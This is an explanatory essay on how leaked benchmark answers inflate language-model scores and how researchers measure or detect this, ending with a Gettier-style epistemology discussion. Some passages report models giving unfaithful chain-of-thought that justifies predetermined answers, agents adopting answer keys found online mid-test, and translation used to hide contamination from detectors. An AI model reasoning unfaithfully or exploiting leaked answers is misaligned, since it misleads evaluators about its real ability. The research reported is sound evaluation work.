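A model that takes "2" from a memorized answer key to the cookie problem might still be able to work out that there are 14 bags. Researchers test this by changing the problem so that the memorized answer no longer helps, while keeping the kind of problem the same.

### New problems written to match old ones

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe GSM1k, a new test their team at the company Scale AI built to match GSM8K. Human writers, working without language models, looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems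 remained.

The comparison between GSM8K and the newer GSM1k depends on the two tests being equally hard. When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models trained on data older than GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

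Some newer models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families. (An earlier version of the study put the largest drop at 13%, the figure in Discover Magazine's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims*.) But even the models with the most inflated scores could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2's score fell 6%, but it could still do grade-school arithmetic well enough to solve more than half of them, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

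The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. This doesn't mean they had memorized nothing, because memory raises a score only on items the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model can solve a share s of the problems and has memorized a share m of the old answers, spread evenly over easy and hard items, its score on the old test is too high by

m(1 − s)

A model that can already solve 95% of a test's problems gains only 2.5 points from memorizing half the test. Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models had probably seen GSM8K problems but could solve new ones anyway. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose accuracy did not drop on new problems, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

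Memorization also probably doesn't fully explain the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but one of the models with the largest drops gave it a fairly low probability. Its developers had used another model to reward correct steps during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on GSM8K's solutions without the problems. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have seen its problems in training.

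### Changed names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) avoids the slow work of writing a thousand new problems by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filling each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. It also includes harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models tested.

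| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

A model that only recited stored answers would score close to zero in the second column, since the new numbers usually change the answer. Even Phi-2 got 41% right. The results are strong evidence against pure recitation. Mirzadeh and colleagues, however, emphasize the drops in score and suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

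Some of those drops may be noise. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) criticize Mirzadeh and colleagues for treating each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, when a score on so few problems is uncertain by several points. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but they defend their own assumptions.

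The drops in the last column are too large to be noise. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but the model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This is a failure of understanding, but it has little to do with leaked answers, because o1-mini did the rest of the calculation correctly with numbers it had not seen. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so students also learn to expect that every number matters.

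### Edits that change the method

If only the numbers in a problem change, the original method still works, so a model could succeed by following a memorized solution and substituting the new numbers. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed a test to rule this out. Twelve doctoral students made a simple edit and a hard edit to each of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Both edits changed the answer and made similarly small changes to the wording, but only the hard edit made the original method fail.

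| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B is the closest example of a model that recalls answers it cannot derive. It solved 32% of the problems from MATH's public training set, but only 7% of the same problems after a simple edit. It did badly on problems from the test set with or without the edit.

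The drop on hard edits is harder to interpret because those problems also need more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. The models hardly ever repeated an old solution word for word. More often, they overlooked the change and solved the original problem.

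For example, one original problem has ten people around a table and asks for the probability that three people chosen at random sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. The edited problem gives the three a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker must therefore be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out the new conditions, reduced them to "all three sit consecutively" and answered 1/12. It got the edited problem right in 10 of 20 attempts, and this mistake accounted for about three of the ten failures.

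In another case, o1-mini did all the mathematics correctly but gave the wrong answer. The edited problem asked for the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation. The model found 10 and 13 and gave both, because the original problem had asked for all solutions. It made this mistake in a quarter of its attempts. A model can therefore derive an answer and still be misled by its memory of the question. Showing models the original problem and its solution first had a similar effect, correcting some errors on the hard edits but causing others, for a net gain of less than five points in most models.

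### Replacing the correct option

Most multiple-choice items have no numbers to change. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses a method that works in any subject by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". An item about the capital of Germany would offer Munich, Hamburg, Cologne and "None of the other answers". A memorized link between the question and "Berlin" no longer matches any option, but anyone who believes Berlin is the capital can still answer correctly.

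On MMLU in English, o3-mini's score fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66% to 9%. The average model lost 57% of its original score. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest losses were mostly relying on memory.

But the same models also had an average loss of 50% on the paper's control, a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been public. Leaked answers can't explain that loss, so they probably explain little of the similar one on MMLU. The paper also reports that losses were larger in each exam's original language, as contamination would produce, but its averages show slightly smaller losses in the original language for both exams.

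GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% that guessing would give, so the model must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". That would be sensible if this option is usually wrong in exams, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest, but it makes the test a poor measure of what the model knows about Germany. The study didn't include step-by-step prompting or a comparison with people.

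In a milder test, Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Qwen3-235B, the best on the original wording, lost almost 15 points. GPT-4o lost nothing, but it had the advantage of answering questions it had reworded itself. These figures are rough because there were only about 17 questions per subject. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, which is so low for a model of its strength that the scoring was probably faulty.

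Many MMLU items, like the one about Germany, ask for facts that nobody could derive. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that even humans usually can't work out the answer to an item about a technical term they have never seen.

Most of the models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, and the scores of those that reason at length before replying generally fell least. By late 2026, models were proving theorems that nobody had proved before, so the proofs were not in any answer key. An inability to derive answers therefore has to be shown for each model and each item.

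### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 problems

The best-documented case of a capable model that had also memorized its test is Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the math version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only the first part of each problem in MATH-500. They checked whether it could complete the problem word for word and whether its continuation contained the right answer.

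One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a general version of the model, continued with "it true that 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power?", then worked through the problem and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question.

The table shows the models' results when they received the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench contains 100 problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out.

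| Model and benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0% | 1% |

The same break appears between two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly and none of the 2025 problems. This is hard to explain unless the older problems were in its training data. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the developers acknowledged possible contamination in their technical report, because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar.

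The completions prove that the model remembered the questions, but they are weaker evidence that it remembered the answers. After writing out the rest of a problem, the model can try to solve it. Its rate of correct answers is almost the same as its rate of exact completions, but this would also happen if it recalled half the questions and then solved nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen models did better than Llama on recent problems, so the model probably does solve some problems.

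### Why random rewards raised the score

The case became well known because of a strange result in reinforcement learning. Normally, training gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. Other researchers had made these rewards random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse.

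Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model already had. Wu and colleagues explain this by a detail of the training method. For each token, the method compares its new probability with its old one:

r = π<sub>new</sub> / π<sub>old</sub>

It is meant to keep r within a band, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. Under random rewards, it pushes a token's probability, on average, back up if it falls below the band and back down if it rises above it. A token that starts at 0.5 can leave the band in either direction. But for a token that starts at 0.85, the top of the band is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token can only be corrected upward. Over time, the model becomes more likely to write what it was already likely to write, including the answers to any test it has memorized.

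Wu and colleagues had measured the starting score with the model's standard chat format, which made this version of Qwen perform much worse. Much of the gain therefore only brought the model back to the level it could reach without the format.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which the model could not have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, even beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. They conclude that memorization explains the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning.

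But besides being new, long strings of arithmetic differ from MATH-500 problems because they need little mathematical insight and their answers are long decimals, so the researchers had to give partial rewards for answers that were nearly right. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of memorization. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that memorized problems are necessary for random rewards to raise accuracy. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, paired with an instruction to solve the math problem. There was no problem to solve or remember, yet accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Two other models, including a Llama, showed the same pattern.

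Random rewards can evidently bring out ability as well as memory. *Checking the Checkers* treats the explanation for Qwen as still open: it could be contamination, the model's habit of reasoning in computer code, or its general strength. The partial-problem test is much better evidence than the response to random rewards that Qwen2.5 had memorized MATH-500.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

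A model can also recall a definition without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives as its main example GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filling a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, GPT-4o agrees that the word doesn't rhyme.

Their argument starts from how exams work for people. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, a function that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a short list of questions S can be enough to exclude all of them. Anyone whose f agrees with f* on S must then have f = f*. Models may misunderstand in other ways. A model has Potemkin understanding if

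f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the questions in S and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong about whether something was an example about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where guessing counts as 1.

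The claim that no person would show this pattern seems too strong. Mazur's physics students could recite Newton's third law, yet most hadn't grasped basic ideas about force. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition may not be enough to show that a person understands. Their only check that people would find the tasks easy was to look at examples. In a further analysis, they also required some correct judgments before crediting a model with the concept, which helped only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got all ten further judgments right, and someone who is right 90% of the time would do that in only about 35% of cases.

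The formal definition is just as strict, since a single slip makes f differ from f*. A model that understands haiku but miscounts a syllable would count as not understanding haiku. A better sign of confusion is a model that rejects its own examples. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to judge examples the models had just produced, GPT-4o's inconsistency was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, but o3-mini's was 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.04. Evidently not every model contradicted itself in this way, even in early 2025. But a consistent model can still be wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others at applying the concepts.

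### Whether a written derivation shows that the answer was derived

When Qwen2.5 answered MATH-500 problems from partial text, it usually wrote coherent reasoning along with the answer, and sometimes working Python code, though the code was never run. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data included worked solutions. If so, the model could have recalled the derivation along with the answer, and asking it to show its work would not reveal whether it can derive the answer itself.

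Even a derivation the model writes itself may not be how it reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and one base model on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Some models consistently gave the same answer to both questions and justified it each time. Asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still said no in 63% of its replies, arguing in one that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

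GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the 4,834 pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on only two pairs when allowed to reason first. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models were biased toward an answer before writing any reasons, though they say that changing the order of the names might instead have changed which facts the models recalled. They also found cases where models solved hard mathematics problems using an illogical step that they presented as sound. When the researchers showed the same model that step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

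A derivation written to fit a recalled answer can still be good evidence of ability. If Tobias, who took his theorem from a book, later writes out a proof, he shows that he can prove it, unless he memorized the proof too. A model may likewise have memorized the published solution to a leaked problem, so a correct derivation for a fresh problem is stronger evidence.

An examiner can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by altering one of them and letting the model continue. Suppose the examiner changes the solution to the robe problem so that the white fiber takes two bolts. A model that relies on the steps should add two and two and answer 4. If the model answers 3 without comment, the number probably came from somewhere else, perhaps from memory. But a model that points out the mistake, corrects it and answers 3 has followed the derivation better than one that answers 4.

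## How much leaked answers raise a score

To measure how much memory raised a model's score, an evaluator would have to know what the same model would have scored without the leak. Tracing one answer to memory isn't enough. Nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model to find out, but researchers can train their own models with some of a benchmark's items in the training data and others left out, then compare the scores on the two groups.

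### Storing an answer and exploiting it

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) were among the first to measure how much leaked answers raise a score. They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, on Wikipedia mixed with copies of a test called SST-5. In SST-5, the model grades sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, and the copies included the correct grades. Magar and Schwartz then fine-tuned the model on the task and took two measurements, each a difference in accuracy between items the model had seen and similar items it had not.

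- Storing is the difference before fine-tuning, when the model fills in a blanked-out grade.
- Exploiting is the difference after fine-tuning, when the model does the actual task.

With 200 copies of the test, storing reached 60% and exploiting almost 40%. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, storing was 15% and exploiting less than 1%, so the model had kept some of the answers but they hardly helped its score.

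When the copies came in the first third of training, exploitation rose as high as 17%, more than the model seemed to have memorized. Magar and Schwartz suggest that the model had "implicit" memories that the fill-in-the-blank test didn't detect. A model may therefore benefit from a leaked answer that it can't reproduce on request.

### Forgetting over long training

BERT was trained on no more than 600 million tokens in these experiments, a tiny amount by current standards. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when training goes on longer. They mixed items from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and WinoGrande, into ordinary web text at random points. Some items appeared 4 times, others up to 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared.

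The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla after the model that made it famous, makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computing power.

| Parameters | Items never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
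| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Putting four copies of each test item in the training data raised the largest model's accuracy by 16 points, and 144 copies nearly eliminated its mistakes. But developers now train most models on far more text than the recommended Chinchilla ratio, which weakens the effect. When the smallest model was trained on 15 times the recommended amount, test items repeated 12 times in its training data gave it no measurable advantage.

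Bordt and colleagues put all the leaked items into one early stretch of training, then continued with clean text to see how the advantage disappears. After five times the Chinchilla amount of new text, the model did no better on items that had appeared 144 times than on items that had never appeared. When they repeated the same 100 million clean tokens instead, the model never completely lost its advantage. Leaked items raised scores more when they were spread evenly through training than when they were clustered at the beginning or the end.

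Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each update. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, what the model learned directly from an update at step s has shrunk by step t to a fraction

w = (1 − γ<sub>s+1</sub>λ)(1 − γ<sub>s+2</sub>λ) … (1 − γ<sub>t</sub>λ)

of its original size. In their experiments, models forgot items faster than this formula implies. Bordt and colleagues therefore use it to estimate the minimum that larger models forget, and conclude that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has run the experiment at that size.

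In one experiment, four benchmarks were inserted four times each into the training data of OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, partway through its training. The model's accuracy on those benchmarks immediately rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain.

In a later experiment, *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread the leaks over a whole training run. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies of an item raised accuracy by about one point and 144 copies by 19, compared with 16 and 43 points for the similar-sized model in the table. The effect grew with model size. A leak can also raise scores on other tests. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge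 by 6.2 points.

If a few stray copies of test items appear early in training, the model should mostly forget them. It is much less likely to forget items leaked in fine-tuning data, such as those NVIDIA's engineers found, because little training follows. A huge training set doesn't guarantee forgetting either. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could still write out most of GSM8K, so the items were probably either very common in its data or present near the end of training.

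### Answers the model has to write out

In a multiple-choice test, a leak only has to make the right option slightly more probable than the others. A memorized solution to a mathematics problem has to survive for hundreds of tokens. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of the correct stored token at position i, the chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens is

P(T) = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>T</sub>

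If a model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaked answers raise scores on the MATH benchmark. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. The gains vanished on reworded problems.

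Long before that, however, a single copy was enough for almost all the models to predict the solutions better than any amount of clean training text would allow, according to curves that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to their results. This looks like another case of models storing answers without using them, although it depends on extending those curves indefinitely. With enough copies, a model becomes more certain of each token as it moves through a solution, and the solution's length no longer matters much.

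Additional training on fresh text weakened the effect here too. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also weakened it, at least in heavily contaminated models, which became worse at predicting the test solutions. The same fine-tuning improved predictions in models trained on fewer than 10 copies.

How much leaked answers raise a score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can stop a model from reciting the rest of a memorized answer.

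These models were too small to solve competition problems, so nearly every point they scored came from the leak.

### Gains when ability cannot help

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, ruled out ability by writing programming tasks with a missing value that nobody could work out. A task might be to filter a list of records by a threshold that could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each task has a meaningless key, and a private list records the value assigned to each key for the experiment. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

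Singh used Mistral 7B and the larger Gemma 4 31B, with 2,048 tasks in Python and the database language SQL. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights), each on the private values for a different half of the tasks. Each task's value therefore appeared 64 times in one adapter's training data (32 in each of two formats) and never in the other's, so differences in task difficulty could not affect the comparison. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 points (Mistral on SQL) to 10.7 points (Gemma on SQL).

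These gains might have been larger if Singh hadn't scaled the adapters down for the test. If a model guesses whenever it can't remember, a gain of 10.7 points over a 25% baseline means it remembered about 14% of the values. The experiment also tested training added to a finished model, and it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary web leaks.

The gains were still 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh renamed the tables and fields. The identifying key stayed the same in every version of a task, so a model that had linked the key to a value could still use it as a cue. This explains the apparent conflict with the MATH experiment, where the cue was the wording itself.

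### Models whose training data are secret

For commercial models, researchers usually have to compare items that probably leaked with items that probably didn't. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the file that needed repair, given a description of the software bug and the name of the project but none of its code.

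| Source of the bug | Correct file named |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 57–71% |
| Newer bugs from the same projects | 50–68% |
| Other popular projects | Up to 53% |

The gap between 76% and 53% could come from leaked answers or from familiarity with the projects, since a programmer who knows a project well can often guess which file a bug is in. The models did nearly as well on newer bugs from the same projects, so most of their success probably came from knowing the projects rather than the test items. The remaining gap of 8 to 10 points could come from memorized items, or from people having checked that the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified were clear.

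Liang and colleagues ran two other tests whose results are harder to explain without memorization. In one, they removed the functions that needed repair from a file and asked models to write them again. In the best case, 35% of the model's five-token sequences matched the original repair on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% on newer bugs from the same projects. In the other, they gave models only the code that came before a repair, and the models reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of tasks, though some repairs are short enough to guess. Like OpenAI's later audit, these results show that models remember repairs, but not how many tasks they would have failed without that memory.

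*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and had GPT-5 judge whether the exact question appeared. It found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 45% of those in MMLU. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions it found online and 75% on the rest.

That 10-point difference is a poor estimate of inflation, because questions that many websites copy may be easier or concern better-known facts. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the items found online, which a general effect of leaks can't explain. The search is also unreliable. It agreed with human checkers on 71% of items, and Reddy M and Karmakar, using different criteria, had found only 13.8% of their MMLU sample online.

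### Why a model's answers rarely reveal a leak

A correct answer looks the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out, and a partial leak barely changes the total score. If a tenth of a 1,000-item test leaks and accuracy on those items rises by 20 percentage points, the overall score rises by 2 points. For a model that gets about half the items right, chance alone commonly moves the score by 1.6 points. The evaluator also doesn't know what the score would have been without the leak.

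Many detectors look at the probabilities a model gives to a text, on the theory that text from its training data will get higher ones. *CleanScore* (2026), which proposes its own way of auditing benchmarks, reports that in earlier research such methods can do no better than random guessing on data from a model's main training. A more rigorous test checks whether a model gives a benchmark's items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. A model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should show no difference. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this test works only if the benchmark leaked as a file, and misses items that leaked one at a time or were reworded.

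Translation can hide leaked test items from a detector. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on MMLU test items in Arabic, then tested them in English. Mistral 7B's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and the other three models gained 3 to 10 points. A probability-based detector applied to the English items did worse than chance for every model. Some of the improvement may have come from more practice with multiple-choice questions, since the comparison models had no equivalent training on other Arabic items. On a second benchmark, which supplies a passage containing each answer, training on the Arabic items had no consistent effect.

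Comparing a model's accuracy on original and reworded items works better, but it also misses some contamination. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried it on 74 versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had contaminated in known ways. It flagged at least 62% of the models in each group that had trained on the original test, and neither of the two that had trained only on legitimate practice items. But it missed every model that had trained on the reworded test. Rewording can also make clean models look contaminated. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the new wording because it was harder.

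Xiao and Cheng also tried to identify clean models by date, since a model can't have trained on a benchmark that didn't exist yet. In one set of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks were older than every model. In a larger set, the few models old enough to be clean were too weak for a useful comparison.

The share of a benchmark that leaked can also differ from the share of an audit's sample that leaked, as *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes. An audit that happens to check mostly clean items will probably find nothing, even if many other items leaked.

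### Agents that find the answer key during the test

A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers while taking the test, even if it never trained on them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened with Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. A second model judged whether the pages the agent had retrieved gave away the answer.

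| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% |

The rate depends heavily on the agent. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60% of 100 MedQA questions, a benchmark on which Tongyi's agent rarely did. Once Tongyi's agent had found an answer, it usually adopted it, and its accuracy on such questions was generally above 95%. (On MedXpertQA it was 73%, but for only 22 questions.)

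Wang and colleagues report that these leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which its searches found no benchmark-related sites. But those 77 may have been harder, and the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. MedMCQA gives a better estimate. The agent got about 97% of questions right when it found their answers, and 84% when it found benchmark-related sites but no leaked question or answer. If the leaks caused this difference, they added about 3 points to the overall score.

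An agent that looks up an answer may well know it by testimony, and research agents are meant to look things up. The score is misleading only if the examiner wanted to measure how well the agent does on questions that nobody has answered online. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes a more direct way to check how much an agent depends on what it finds. The examiner supplies the correct value in one run and a matched incorrect value in another, then checks whether the score is higher with the correct value.

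### The range the evidence supports

Planted leaks in larger models give similar results. Llama-2-7B models trained on a test set gained an average of 18.7 points on the original wording relative to the reworded one, and 6.2 after a single pass. *CleanScore* notes that Xiao and Cheng don't report how much of the benefit carried over to the reworded items, so the full gain may have been larger. OLMo-7B gained 17 points from four fresh copies, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 19 from 144 copies spread over a long training run.

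Public models mostly show much smaller gains. Xiao and Cheng applied the same comparison to 47 of them on four benchmarks. The median gain was zero, and 95% of the gains were below about 3.5 points. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Ranking the models by their scores on reworded items barely changed their order. They conclude that contamination raises most models' scores by similar amounts, but a median of zero could also mean that most models gained almost nothing. The comparison could also miss leaks that helped with both wordings or that affected the Llama-2 models used as the clean reference. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, other researchers found drops of up to 8% on GSM1k, which are in the same range.

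On multiple-choice tests, a few copies of an item in a long training run probably add about a point or less, while repeated or late copies can add 15 to 20. Gains above 40 points have appeared only in small models that trained briefly on dozens of copies or more. On tests with long written answers, a leak may add nothing until the model can reproduce whole solutions, and after that it can raise the score from the model's real level to nearly perfect. For agents with web access, the gain was about 3 points on the most exposed medical test and probably smaller on the others, but an agent that finds answers more often could gain more.

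A strong model gains less from the same leak. If ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could have solved the leaked GSM8K items without the leak as often as it solved the other items, the leak added only about 5 points to its 91% score. Nobody has measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks the leading models would have failed without the leak, so it is unknown how much the leak raised their scores.

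## When an evaluator is right about a model on contaminated evidence

People act on benchmark scores without knowing how much a leak has added to them. Suppose that Marta, who buys software for a group of schools, needs a model that can solve at least 80% of new grade-school word problems. She runs a public test of 1,000 problems, the model answers 910 correctly, and she concludes that it meets her requirement. She doesn't know that the model was trained on the test and its answer key, and that it answered from memory. But the model has also learned to solve such problems, and would get about 90% of new ones right.

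Marta's belief is true, and she has the kind of evidence people normally accept. But she would have seen the same score even if the model could not do simple addition.

### Bad luck canceled by good

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, gives a recipe for producing cases like this.

1. Take a belief with as much justification as knowledge needs, and suppose that by bad luck it is false.
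2. Leave the justification alone and add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true.

In a simpler version of Marta's case, the model has memorized the test and can't solve any other problem, so she is wrong about the model. In her actual case, the developer also trained the model on enough other arithmetic for it to learn the method. She is now right, although her evidence is the same in both cases.

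Zagzebski argues that adding a further condition to true belief can't rule out Gettier cases unless that condition guarantees truth. If the condition allows even rare errors, someone can meet it by accident with a belief that would have been false, except that a second accident makes it true. If it allows no errors, the separate requirement that the belief be true is redundant.

One of her examples closely resembles Marta's situation. A patient has all the symptoms of virus X, and a blood test shows very high levels of antibodies against it, so Dr. Jones diagnoses virus X. But the symptoms come from an unknown virus, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. The patient has also just caught virus X again, too recently for it to affect the symptoms or the test. The diagnosis is correct, but the new infection produced none of the evidence Dr. Jones used. Marta's score likewise came from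 the leaked answers, not from the ability she inferred.

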